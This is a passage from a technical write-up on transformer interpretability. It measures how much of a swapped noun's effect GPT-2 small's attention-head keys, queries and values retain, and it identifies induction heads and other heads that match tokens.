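| Key | 3 | 1.125 | 36% | 0.32 | 16.2% | 6.7% |
| Value | 4 | 2 | 64% | 0.14 | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| Query | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The retained fraction is a projection's distance divided by the distance at the read it comes from. The fractions here add up to 100% only because exactly one projection reads each number. If the key read both the first and second numbers, it would keep 100%, and the value would still keep 64%. Heads can overlap in the same way, so their fractions are not shares of a fixed total.

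The meaning of the fraction also depends on the distance at the read. A key that keeps 10% of a distance of 50 nats has a distance of 5 nats, which allows at most 0.3% wrong guesses, while a key that keeps half of a distance of 1 nat allows up to 30%. The first key can distinguish the two texts far better, although the second is more selective. A report of such a test should include both the fraction and the distance.

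### The same calculation on a sphere

After normalisation, every state in GPT-2 lies on a sphere, so the clouds are patches on its surface. Murphy approximates each patch by a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays the role of a Gaussian for directions. Scaling the sphere to radius 1, its density is

$$p(y) = C_{767}(\kappa)\, e^{\kappa\, m \cdot y}$$

where $m$ is the direction of the true state, $\kappa$ sets how tightly the readings cluster around it, and $C_{767}(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. Murphy chooses $\kappa$ so that the average cosine between a reading and the true state matches that of the real noise.

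The overlap of two of these patches has a closed form. The square root of the product of the two densities is proportional to $e^{\kappa\,(m_1+m_2)\cdot y/2}$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $m_1$ and $m_2$, then $(m_1 + m_2)/2$ has length $\cos(\theta/2)$, which gives another patch with a lower concentration. The coefficient is therefore

$$\mathrm{BC} = \frac{C_{767}(\kappa)}{C_{767}\big(\kappa \cos(\theta/2)\big)}$$

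Murphy writes $\cos(\theta/2)$ in the equivalent form $\sqrt{(1 + m_1 \cdot m_2)/2}$. An angle of 5 degrees gives a distance of about 2.9 nats and a coefficient of 0.05 when the noise scale is 0.5, but only 0.73 nats and a coefficient of 0.48 when the noise scale is 1.

At a given read, the coefficient depends only on the angle between the two states, so ranking token swaps by Bhattacharyya distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity. Geometric measures of this kind can mislead in ordinary models, but this model was fine-tuned with noise. If the noise hides a distinction that matters for prediction, the model predicts worse, so training tends to increase the angle between those states. Angles in the noisy model should therefore reflect which distinctions the model uses better than angles in the original do.

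Murphy's experiments on a vision transformer give some support for this. On 200 photographs, blurring, shifting the hue, adding noise and reducing the contrast changed the model's state by different amounts, even when they changed the pixels by the same amount. The model was most sensitive to blurring and least sensitive to reduced contrast.

### From the read to the query, key and value

A head's key in the noisy model is $W_K(\gamma \odot y + \beta)$, plus the head's own bias. To find how much the key retains, Murphy separates what the key matrix reads from how it scales the result. Apart from a constant, the key equals

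$$S\,P\,y$$

Here the 64 rows of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span everything the key can read, and $S$ is an invertible 64 × 64 matrix that stretches and rotates the output of $P$. Someone who knows $S$ and the constant can undo both, so the overlap depends only on $P$.

The reading $w = P y$ lies inside a 64-dimensional ball of radius 1, because projection can shorten a vector but cannot lengthen it. Its density is

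$$g(w) = \frac{C_{767}(\kappa)}{C_{703}\!\left(\kappa\sqrt{1-|Pm|^2}\,\sqrt{1-|w|^2}\right)}\; e^{\kappa\, Pm \cdot w}\,\big(1-|w|^2\big)^{703/2 - 1}$$

where 703 = 767 − 64 is the number of dimensions that the key discards. The exponential pulls readings towards the projected state $Pm$. The other two factors account for all the points on the sphere that project to the same $w$.

The overlap of two such densities has no convenient formula, so Murphy estimates it by sampling. Half of the sample points $w_n$ come from each text's density, and the estimate is

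$$\widehat{\mathrm{BC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{2\sqrt{g_1(w_n)\,g_2(w_n)}}{g_1(w_n)+g_2(w_n)}$$

Each term is 1 where the two texts are equally likely to have produced the point, and close to 0 where one is far more likely than the other. The same procedure works for the query and the value, with $W_Q$ or $W_V$ in place of $W_K$.

Sampling becomes unreliable at large distances because the overlap then comes almost entirely from points halfway between the two clouds, where few samples fall. A calculation with Gaussian clouds suggests that $N$ samples are reliable up to a distance of roughly $\ln N$, or about 9 nats for 10,000 samples. Beyond that, the estimate usually misses most of the overlap, so the distance comes out too large. This would affect selective heads most, since a key that keeps half of a 50-nat difference has a true distance of 25 nats. Drawing the samples from a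 cloud centred between the two states should largely solve the problem.

For small angles, the sphere is nearly flat and the calculation becomes much simpler. At a noise scale of 0.5, states 21 degrees apart have a distance of about 50 nats, and the flat formula is within 1% of the exact one. In the flat case, the retained fraction is just the share of the squared difference that lies in the directions the key reads:

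$$\text{retained fraction} \approx \frac{|P\,(z_1 - z_2)|^2}{|z_1 - z_2|^2}$$

The noise scale cancels, so this fraction should depend much less on the budget than the distances do. For a quick test without fine-tuning, a researcher can take the normalised states from the original GPT-2 small, find perpendicular directions that span what $W_K$ reads after the scaling by $\gamma$, and compute the fraction. This shortcut follows from the algebra, but it omits everything that fine-tuning changes, so how well it reproduces Murphy's measurements is an open question.

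Having only 64 dimensions does not by itself make the fraction low. In wireless sensing, *Theoretical Analysis for the CommSense Measurement System* (Jana, Mishra and Khan, 2025) uses the Bhattacharyya bound to compare radio signals before and after reducing them from hundreds of numbers to a few. About ten well-chosen directions were enough to detect an object nearly as well as the full signal, and further directions added mostly noise.

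### Why a single read does not limit an attention head

Processing a noisy reading, even with added randomness, cannot make two texts easier to distinguish, because anyone with the original reading could apply the same processing themselves. This is the data-processing inequality. It implies that processing never lowers the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures overlap. A key's coefficient is therefore never lower than that of its read, and its retained fraction never exceeds 100%.

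The same rule limits an MLP. Because it works on one position at a time, its output cannot separate two texts better than its read does. But an attention head combines reads from many positions, which together can separate the texts much better than any one of them alone.

The noise at each position is independent, so the overlaps multiply. Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett (2024) use this property in *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces* to combine separate noisy descriptions of the same data. The coefficient of two descriptions combined is the product of their separate coefficients, so their distances add.

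Consider a head that attends equally to ten positions, where a token swap shifts the value at each position by 2 and the noise is independent with scale 1. The distance at each position is $4/8 = 0.5$, which allows up to 30% wrong guesses about which text the head read. Averaging the ten values leaves the shift at 2 but reduces the noise to $1/\sqrt{10}$, so the distance rises to 5, ten times the distance at any one position, and the limit on wrong guesses falls to 0.3%. The ten reads also have a combined distance of 5, so averaging loses none of the distinction between the texts.

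Only the joint distribution of all the reads available to a head limits the head's output. Murphy measures single reads and their projections and leaves the joint calculation for future work.

### Using the same noise for both texts

Noise from earlier reads makes two runs of the same text produce different states. At layer 5's MLP, for example, eleven noisy reads have already affected each position's state: two in each of the five earlier layers and the attention read in layer 5. If the researcher runs "stranger" and "visitor" with separate noise, some of the difference between the runs therefore comes from the noise rather than the words.

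Murphy removes this by giving both texts the same sequence of noise vectors at all earlier reads, a technique known as common random numbers. The remaining difference comes mainly from the swap. Murphy averages the coefficient over several noise sequences.

Sharing the earlier noise between runs can make the texts easier to distinguish than they would be for someone who doesn't know that noise. Suppose a one-number state differs by 3 between the texts, the local noise has standard deviation 1, and the earlier noise shifts the state with standard deviation 2. With shared noise, the shift is the same in both runs, so the Bhattacharyya distance is $9/8 = 1.125$ and the coefficient is 0.32. For an observer who doesn't know the shift, the total variance is $1 + 4 = 5$, so the distance is $9/(8 \times 5) = 0.225$ and the coefficient is 0.80.

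Murphy shows that sharing the noise can lower the average coefficient but cannot raise it, so the texts look at least as distinguishable as they are to that observer. A finding that a read hardly distinguishes the texts therefore also holds without shared noise, while a finding that it distinguishes them well may be an overstatement. Murphy also describes sharing the noise of only the first $k$ reads between the two runs. As $k$ falls from all the reads to none, the coefficient rises or stays the same. A retained fraction divides one shared-noise distance by another, so some of the overstatement probably cancels.

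Which version is more relevant depends on whether later parts of the model can use the earlier noise. Attention can carry noise from one position to others, so states at different positions may share some of it. To test whether the model uses this shared noise, Murphy ran the same text many times and took each position's state from a different run. In GPT-2, mixing runs this way in early layers made predictions slightly worse, which suggests that the model benefits somewhat when the noise is consistent across positions. In later layers, mixing helped slightly.

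### What a random projection would retain

The chance level of about one twelfth, against which a retained fraction has to be judged, follows from symmetry in the flat case. Scale the difference to length 1 and measure it along 767 perpendicular axes. The squared components add up to 1, and in a random orientation every axis has the same average, 1/767. A projection onto 64 axes therefore keeps on average

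$$\frac{64}{767} \approx 8.3\%$$

An exercise in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derives the general rule that a random projection from $d$ dimensions to $k$ retains an average share of $k/d$. A lemma in *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026), a geometry paper, shows that the retained share follows a Beta distribution, here with parameters 32 and 351.5. The standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points, and 90% of random projections keep between about 6% and 11%.

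Murphy's measured level of about 0.1 is a little higher. Rounding may explain some of the gap, and so may the learned vector $\gamma$, which scales up certain entries before the projection. The output of a random matrix then depends more on those entries, where token differences may be larger.

Under the exact distribution, a few of the 108 heads in layers 2 to 10 would exceed 11% by luck, so a head that keeps 12% on a single noun pair is unremarkable. A bound from the same exercise shows that a head would keep twice the average share by luck less than once in 18,000 draws, so a head that keeps 20% needs another explanation.

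The particular swap need not be the explanation. Trained key projections do not read random directions, and many may read the directions in which the residual stream varies most, whatever the token. If a head keeps 20% of the difference and the other heads in its layer do too, that head is not especially sensitive to nouns.

### Strong and weak keys look the same

The matrix $S$ dropped out of the calculation because anyone who knows $S$ can undo its effect. This has a consequence that Murphy does not state, so what follows is an inference from the paper's algebra.

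Dividing every entry of a head's key matrix by 100 divides $S$ by 100 and leaves $P$ unchanged, so the retained fraction stays the same. The noise enters before the projection, so it shrinks by the same factor as the difference between the texts. The head's attention, however, becomes almost even whatever the tokens are. If two positions had scores of 2 and 0, they now have 0.02 and 0, and their attention weights go from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.505 and 0.495. (The key's bias adds the same amount to every position's score, so it doesn't affect the softmax.)

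It makes sense to ignore the overall strength of a key, because dividing all of a head's key weights and biases by 100 and multiplying its query weights and biases by 100 leaves every attention score unchanged. A measure that depended on the key's strength alone would have different values for two models that behave identically. The combined strength of the query and key does matter, however, and the retained fraction doesn't measure it.

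Uneven strength can also make the percentage retained misleading. If the key in the flat example contains the first entry of the state multiplied by 0.01 and the second at full strength, it retains 100% of the difference (3, 4, 0), with the first entry counted in full. But the first entry will hardly affect the head's attention unless the query is about a hundred times larger along that number. A head could therefore retain nearly all of the difference between "stranger" and "visitor" in a part of its key that its queries barely use.

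Measuring how strongly a retained distinction changes attention requires multiplying the change in the key by an actual query, as in the replacement tests. Computing this for queries from many texts, along with the retained fraction, would separate heads whose keys merely contain a distinction from heads whose attention depends on it.

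## Which heads in GPT-2 small register a swapped noun

Murphy used the retained fraction to compare all 108 attention heads in layers 2 to 10 of GPT-2 small, looking for heads whose keys keep more of the difference than expected by chance when one noun replaces another. Most heads did no better than chance. Seven did clearly better, and five of those are strong induction heads.

### How the experiment worked

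The texts came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Murphy made 80 pairs by replacing only one noun in a passage with a random noun from the same category. He then ran both texts of each pair through the noisy version of GPT-2 small with a total budget of 15,000 nats.

The sentences about the stranger and the visitor suggest why the budget matters. At the words after the noun, the distance between the two sentences grew gradually with depth. With 15,000 nats, it was already large in the early layers. With a smaller budget, the model processed the two sentences more similarly until the last few layers, which would leave the middle-layer heads little difference to respond to.

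Murphy also excluded pairs whose two texts were more than 50 nats apart at layer 5's attention read, at the position just after the noun. Such large changes were easy to distinguish almost everywhere in the model, which hid the differences between heads. The table shows this effect for a key that keeps a chance-level 10% of the distance and a selective key that keeps 50%. The percentages in the table are upper limits on the error rate of the best possible guess about which text the key came from.

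| Distance at the read | Key that keeps 10% | Key that keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.5 nats, up to 30% wrong | 2.5 nats, up to 4% wrong |
| 50 nats | 5 nats, up to 0.3% wrong | 25 nats, almost never wrong |
| 500 nats | 50 nats, almost never wrong | 250 nats, almost never wrong |

At 500 nats, every head in the layer can distinguish the texts, whether or not training shaped its key to do so. The retained fraction could still differ between heads, because it depends much more on the direction of the difference than on its size. But a drastic swap, such as "quickly" for "stranger", probably also spreads the difference into directions that many heads read.

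The limit depends only on the size of the difference at one read, not on how any head responds to it, so it does not favour particular heads. However, it restricts the results to mild swaps. It applies only at layer 5, and because distances tend to grow with depth, the same pairs may be further apart in layers 6 to 10.

### The seven heads

The seven heads that stood out from the chance level of about 0.1 are all in the middle layers. Murphy compared them with Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* (2022), a set of heatmaps showing the prefix-matching score of every head in about 40 open models. Five of the seven have high prefix-matching scores.

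Murphy names four of the seven heads: L5H5, L6H9, L5H8 and L4H7. The other three are very probably L5H1, L7H2 and L7H10. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the same kind of score for GPT-2 small on 128 sequences, each made of 100 random tokens repeated once. Five heads scored between 0.85 and 0.94, and the next highest scored 0.47, so there is little doubt about which heads count as strong.

| Head | Score on repeated random tokens | Inputs that keep more than chance | Description in other work |
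|---|---|---|---|
| L5H1 (inferred) | 0.936 | Key | Induction, mostly after two or more matching tokens |
| L5H5 | 0.927 | Key | Induction |
| L6H9 | 0.925 | Key | Induction |
| L7H10 (inferred) | 0.914 | Key | Induction |
| L7H2 (inferred) | 0.849 | Key | Induction |
| L5H8 | Outside the top ten (at most 0.367) | Key | "Fuzzy" induction |
| L4H7 | Outside the top ten (at most 0.367) | Query, key and value | Attends to its own position |

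If this identification is right, the experiment found every strong induction head in the model without using a repeated token. This is unlikely to be luck, because seven heads drawn at random from the 48 in layers 4 to 7 would include all five strong induction heads only about once in 80,000 draws.

L5H0, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H1, which had middling scores of between 0.42 and 0.48 in the ranking by Yamagiwa and colleagues, seem not to have stood out. They may find the repeated token in another way. L9H6 and L9H9, for example, are among the heads that copy the name into the answer in the sentences about Mary and John, and these depend on earlier heads through their queries.

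### What the keys seem to contain

In the standard account of induction, swapping the first A should change the induction head's key at the next position but not its query or value there. The measurements fit this account for six of the seven heads. Their queries and values kept about as much of the difference as a random projection would, while their keys kept much more.

The design never repeats the swapped noun, so the result suggests that induction heads record the previous token at every position, whether or not that token appears again. This is an inference, because the retained fraction does not show what the difference consists of.

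Three details support the inference. The two nouns in each pair belong to the same category, so a key that recorded only the category would not change. Other heads in the same layer start from the same noisy read but stay near chance, so the difference is not one that any trained key would keep. In layer 5, the extra share that the selective keys retain shrinks towards chance with distance from the swapped noun. A record of the previous token should be strongest one position after the swap, while a record of the general topic should last longer.

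That decline is in the share, not in the distance itself. The two texts can still be easy to distinguish many words later, but by then they differ mostly in directions to which the induction heads' keys are not especially sensitive.

The decline should also differ between heads. Researchers who inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small found that L5H1 responds mainly when at least two tokens in a row match, while one is enough for L5H5. When they altered natural examples so that just one token still matched, L5H1's average attention to the expected position fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, and L5H5's stayed at about 0.45. L5H1's key must therefore contain information about the previous two tokens. Two positions after the noun, it should still show a large share of the swap's effect, but L5H5's key could already be back near chance.

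### Other evidence that the key carries the previous token

Wang and colleagues had already traced where induction heads get this information in the sentences about Mary and John. They applied path patching to the induction heads' keys at the word after the first "John", using a second text with three unrelated names, and found that the previous-token heads L4H11 and L2H2 mattered most. They found no significant effect when they ran the same test on the induction heads' queries at the second "John". This counts against the alternative mechanism, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first "John" into the query.

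The model's weights support the same conclusion without running any text. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 10,296 pairs of heads by how much their key subspaces overlap, did the same for queries and values, and checked whether pairs of induction heads came near the top. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.0015 for a random one. Ranking by keys scored 0.685, by queries 0.199 and by values only 0.009. Induction heads therefore read a similar part of the residual stream through their keys, one that most other heads' keys do not read, but they share almost nothing distinctive in what they read through their values.

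*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a report on a two-week research project, looks at the content more directly. The author trained sparse autoencoders on the keys and queries of an induction head in a two-layer model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few active components, called features, which are often easier to interpret than the vector itself. Typical query features corresponded to "I am X" and typical key features to "I follow X", where X was either one common token or a group of related ones.

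Removing a single key feature, "I follow D", while the model completed "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D" reduced the probability of the correct next token, "urs", from 0.88 to 0.008. Keeping only that feature gave 0.78. So in this small model, the record of the previous token makes induction work.

The features in L5H1 of GPT-2 small looked similar, but the evidence is weaker because the real head gave "urs" an attention weight of 0.63, while the version rebuilt from features gave it only 0.13. Group features can also miss a token swap. One key feature in the two-layer model was active after "is", "are" and "become", so exchanging two of those words would leave it unchanged. In GPT-2 small, swapping in random nouns from the same category did change the keys, so the keys must distinguish many nouns, but they could still be the same for close synonyms.

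### L5H8: an induction head's key without its attention

L5H8 has a prefix-matching score near zero in the noisy model, but its key retains an unusually large share of the swap. Murphy takes this as a sign that the retained fraction can reveal induction-related structure that attention scores miss, and notes in support that Wang and colleagues described L5H8 as a fuzzy induction head.

That label is weaker support than it sounds. Elsewhere, a fuzzy induction head is one that accepts similar tokens as matches, but Wang and colleagues called L5H8 "fuzzy" because its attention was hard to interpret. At the second "John", L5H8 attended more to the word after the first "John" than to any other token except the one at the start, but the weight was below 0.1. They gave L5H9 the same label because it attended to that word and also to tokens before "John". L5H9 seems not to be among the seven, so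 the label does not reliably indicate a selective key.

L5H8 also had little effect on the answer. After removing two heads that lower the correct name's logit, Wang and colleagues removed L5H8 from their circuit, and the logit difference between the two names fell from 4.07 to 3.83. Removing L5H9 instead lowered the difference to 3.33.

The key and attention-score results for L5H8 could both be right. Its key may encode the previous token while its queries rarely match that encoding, at least on random tokens. The match may be a little better in ordinary sentences, which would explain the small but correctly placed attention to the word after "John". Alternatively, L5H8 may contain the noun only in a part of its key that hardly affects any attention score, which the retained fraction would still count in full.

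A researcher could separate these explanations by repeating the swapped noun later in the text and multiplying the change in L5H8's key by its real query at the repeat. A sizeable change in score relative to L5H5's would mean that L5H8 performs a weak form of induction, while a change near zero would mean that its key merely contains the noun. So far, five of the seven heads are firmly linked to induction, and L5H8 is a plausible sixth.

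### L4H7: sensitive through every input

L4H7 also has a prefix-matching score near zero, but unlike the other six, it keeps an unusual share of the difference in its query and value as well as its key. An induction head would not do this at the word after the swapped noun.

Yamagiwa and colleagues describe L4H7 as an identity head, which attends mainly to its own position. On random tokens, its average attention weight from a position to itself was 0.358, the sixth highest in the model. The other nine heads in the top ten were all in layers 0 to 3. They noticed L4H7 because of its weight matrices. They matched each head with the later head whose value matrix overlaps most with what the first head writes, then added up the overlaps for each receiving head. L4H7 had the largest total. Its own output overlaps strongly with the keys of many later heads.

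This fits the measurements on text well. A head whose value input reads most of what earlier heads have written at its position will also read what they wrote about the preceding noun. For L4H7, that information must come from layers 0 to 3, because L4H11 is in the same layer and L4H7 cannot read its output. The rougher previous-token heads in layers 2 and 3 are likely sources.

The sensitivity of L4H7's query and key is harder to explain. Researchers who inspected all 144 heads called it a weak or non-standard duplicate-token head. But a duplicate-token head compares the current token with earlier ones, so its query and key at "suddenly" should not depend on the word before. Perhaps L4H7 attends to its own position by matching everything present there, including what other heads have added, but nobody appears to have tested this.

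L4H7 could also pass information about the noun to the induction heads, since its output overlaps with later keys. Any such contribution was minor in the sentences about Mary and John, where L4H11 and L2H2 contributed most to those keys.

The retained fraction for L4H7 probably reflects a real effect that has little to do with induction. Comparing keys alone would have grouped this head with the induction heads, but its query and value measurements distinguish it from them. This is a good reason to measure all three inputs before naming a head.

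### What the experiment leaves out

All of these results come from one small model, fine-tuned with noise at one budget. Several selective heads have high prefix-matching scores in the noisy version, which suggests that they kept their roles, but Murphy leaves open when findings in such a model carry over to the original. Every swap replaced a noun with another noun of its category, so the results may not generalize to punctuation, verbs or names.

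The experiment did not test whether any of the seven heads uses the noun. Murphy did not replace a key and measure the effect on the head's attention, its output or the model's prediction. The texts also contained no deliberate repetition for the induction heads to act on.

Murphy first compared all 108 heads on their keys, then measured queries and values only for the heads that stood out, so a head that registers the noun only through its query or value would not appear among the seven.

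The most useful missing measurement is at the swapped noun. Induction heads can only have the noun in their keys at the next word if a previous-token head has read it through its value at the noun's own position. The distance there means little, but a researcher could still check whether each head's value keeps a larger share than chance and than the other heads in its layer. If L4H11 or L2H2 kept an unusually large share, the same 80 pairs would show both ends of the route by which the noun reaches the induction heads.

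## From one swap to a rule: trying many tokens and finding what the head matches

Murphy's 80 noun pairs show that a few keys keep more of the difference between two nouns than expected by chance, but they don't show which nouns each head distinguishes. A head whose key separates "stranger" from "visitor" might distinguish all nouns from one another, or it might group most words for people together and treat a few of them differently. To find the rule, a researcher has to try many tokens and see where the head's response changes.

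### Sweeping one position through many tokens

The simplest way to find what a head matches is to try many tokens at one position and keep the rest of the text fixed. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) did this with an early head in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier research had found that the head attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model compute the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, the head also links the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of a year. Haiku's tokeniser splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1".

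The tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 this way, but when Luger and colleagues swept the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features active in individual examples showed this limit. Those features, "current token is 1" on the key side and the three-digit ending on the query side, were consistent with the head linking all the years.

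A single swap would probably have been misleading. Replacing 1776 with 1850 would suggest that the head treats all years alike, and replacing it with 1990 would suggest that it responds to something particular to 1776. Even a sweep in steps of a hundred would miss the boundary, because 1900 lies below it. Running a thousand short prompts takes little compute, so there is little reason not to try every year.

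### Sweeping two positions at once

Many heads compare two tokens, so what they respond to depends on the pair. Luger and colleagues found a head in Haiku's middle layers whose attention runs mostly between names of places, with some people and teams. Examples from ordinary text didn't reveal the rule, so the researchers wrote their own. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country listed that is outside Europe.

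Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", each with one foreign city among the five. In 98% of them, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities, compared with 20% expected by chance. They call this same-set suppression.

Luger and colleagues took the head's query for each country and its key for each city from short neutral sentences, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities were mildly similar, at +0.17. The head's projections therefore reverse the sign of a similarity that earlier layers had built.

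Subtracting averages helps with any grid of this kind. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits a head's score into four parts, where $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are the average query and key:

$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k \;+\; \bar q \cdot (k - \bar k) \;+\; (q - \bar q) \cdot \bar k \;+\; (q - \bar q) \cdot (k - \bar k)$$

The second part shows which keys the head favours regardless of the query, and the fourth shows which particular pairs match. The two parts that contain $\bar k$ on its own are the same for every position the query can attend to, so they cancel in the softmax.

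Here is an example with invented scores:

| Query | Key: Madrid | Key: Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 1 | 4 |
| Kenya | 3 | 2 |

Nairobi scores one point more than Madrid on average, so the head has a slight general preference for it. The remainder is +1 for each foreign city and −1 for each country's own city. Someone who tested only Spain would see a three-point gap between the two cities and might attribute all of it to the mismatch, although one point comes from the general preference.

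### When the visible token is not what the head matches

In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with an attention weight of 0.87. The word "a" itself does not explain this weight.

Luger and colleagues found that the largest contribution to the score came from a query feature for Ivory Coast paired with a key feature for Zambia. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They searched for heads that attend from "a" to that name and found an earlier one that also writes Zambian features at "a". This is K-composition, as in induction heads, except that the information came from further back than the previous token.

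To test the explanation, they replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. The replacements could differ in length, because the head only attends backwards and every token before the country stayed in place.

| Name in place of "Ivory Coast" | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast (original) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | median 0.27 |

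The typical African country already lowers the weight by 0.60, so the country matching the passage doesn't explain the whole drop of 0.79. The Zambia swap alone would not have shown this. The evidence for same-set suppression is the smaller gap between 0.27 and 0.08, and something about "Ivory Coast" itself accounts for the rest. In the sentences about cities, the head attended *to* the name that didn't fit, whereas here it attends *from* it. Luger and colleagues take both as cases of a broader behaviour that they have only partly described.

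The explanation suggests another swap, which the paper does not report. Replacing "chikumbuso" with the name of a nonprofit elsewhere should remove the Zambian feature from the key at "a" and lower the attention, while replacing "a" with "one" should have much less effect. A researcher who swaps only the two tokens that the attention weight connects could miss the effect of "chikumbuso".

### Scoring every pair of tokens from the weights

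A full grid over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has about 2.5 billion cells, too many to fill by running texts. But the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ gives a score for any two stream vectors, so anyone who can guess which vector represents each token can compute the grid from the weights without running any text.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues did this for L10H7 in GPT-2 small in *Copy Suppression* (2023). After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers lean towards predicting "love" again. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the right answer, "war". If the head generally suppresses predicted tokens that have already appeared, its query should represent the token the model is about to predict, and its key should represent the token at the earlier position.

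For the query they therefore used $u_a$, the direction in the stream that raises the logit of token $a$. For the key they used $m_b$, the output of the first MLP layer for token $b$, because in GPT-2 small this output seems to carry a token's identity better than the original embedding. The score for each pair is then

$$S_{ab} = u_a^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, m_b$$

For 95.72% of tokens, the largest entry in row $a$ was $S_{aa}$, the match between predicting a token and seeing it. Using $m_a$ for the query too made the match stand out much less, so L10H7 does more than match copies of the current token. The same tables are less useful for the heads that copy names into the answer in the sentences about Mary and John. In the best version for those heads, the matching token had a median rank of 561 in its row.

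McDougall and colleagues tested whether the table describes what L10H7 does on real text. They took the 5% of predictions that the head helped most and, in each, the two tokens it attended to most. They then kept only the part of the head's key input that pointed along $m_b$. The average attention weight had been 0.21. The median change was −0.09, and a quarter of the tokens lost 0.19 or more. The median loss fell to 0.06 with a better stand-in for the key, taken from a run in which each token could attend only to itself and to the beginning of the text.

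The query did worse. Computing attention from only its $u_a$ part preserved 25% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Allowing related words to count as matches, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token, raised this to 61%. The paper's headline result, that copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect, doesn't check the scores in the table, because that test kept the head's real attention weights and restricted only the output. It kept the output that came from the 5% of tokens the model was predicting most strongly and, of that, only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit.

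The rule in the table is broadly right, but the table is a poor guide to how strongly the head applies that rule in a given sentence. It also treats each token separately, while the head responds similarly to related words. In 42% of cases with substantial attention, the attended token was among the ten that L10H7 suppressed most but was not the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". Swapping two such words should change the head's response less than swapping unrelated ones.

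*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses pieces of the weights instead of whole tokens. It splits each query and key matrix into a sum of simple subcomponents that each read one direction, much as Cao and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. Multiplying the two sums gives the QK matrix as a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, each pair with a fixed strength. One can read these strengths directly from the weights or multiply them by how active the subcomponents are in a given text. Neither requires guessing which vector represents a token.

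### Writing a score as pairs of features

In later layers the stream at a position holds much more than the current token, as the word "a" showed. Kamath and colleagues handle this by splitting each stream vector into features with sparse autoencoders. If the query position has features $f_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and the key position has features $g_n$ with strengths $c_n$, the attention score is

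$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_m \sum_n a_m c_n\; f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, g_n \;+\; \text{terms for the biases and for what the features miss}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. They call the terms QK attributions. Sorting them by size shows which pairs of features produce the score. The part that depends only on the weights is the same for every text, so one can compute it once for every pair of features, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* does.

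Kamath and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" forward appear to combine a match for any name with a match for the name of an aunt or uncle. To check this, they removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" from the key inputs of these heads only. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads attend to the name when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many.

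The previous-token step also depends on meaning. The heads that mark "Sally" as following "Aunt" match a "first name" feature in the query with a "title before a name" feature in the key. Cao and colleagues found something similar in L4H11, which attends to the previous token partly because that token is a name.

When the prompt has "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary", two matches contribute to the score independently:

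- "Mary" in the query matches "token after Mary" in the key.
- "Name of aunt/uncle" in the query matches "name of aunt/uncle" in the key.

Kamath and colleagues saw no strong contribution from cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", so it is easy to turn the feature labels into predictions for token swaps. Replacing the first "Mary" with "Jane" should remove the "Mary" match and leave the "name of aunt/uncle" match, and replacing the first "Aunt" with "Captain" should do the opposite. Replacing "Aunt" with "Uncle" might change very little. A researcher who tried only "Jane" would find that the head matches exact tokens but miss that it also matches family roles, and one who tried only "Captain" would do the reverse.

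The method also explains fuzzy induction. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Haiku that attends from the end of "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". There was no earlier "gleam" to match. The strongest pair was a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound, so the head matches a repeated sound instead of a repeated token. The copying is still literal, because the line break at the attended position raises the logit of a line break. They also found heads that match words across languages, opposites, and relatives such as "aunt" and "uncle".

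Based on its labels, such a head should react the same way to "dream" and "stream" but differently to "cloud", though this is a prediction, not a reported test. Luger and colleagues note that their induction score, which counts only exact repeats, does not measure fuzzy matching.

Some heads respond to whether two features agree. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow, and no when "yellow" is replaced with "red". Kamath and colleagues found that the yellow–banana pair raises the scores of some heads, which they call concordance heads, and lowers those of others, which they call discordance heads. The red–banana pair does the reverse. When the researchers weakened one "yellow" feature and strengthened one "red" feature in the query inputs of these heads, attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and Haiku's answer changed to no.

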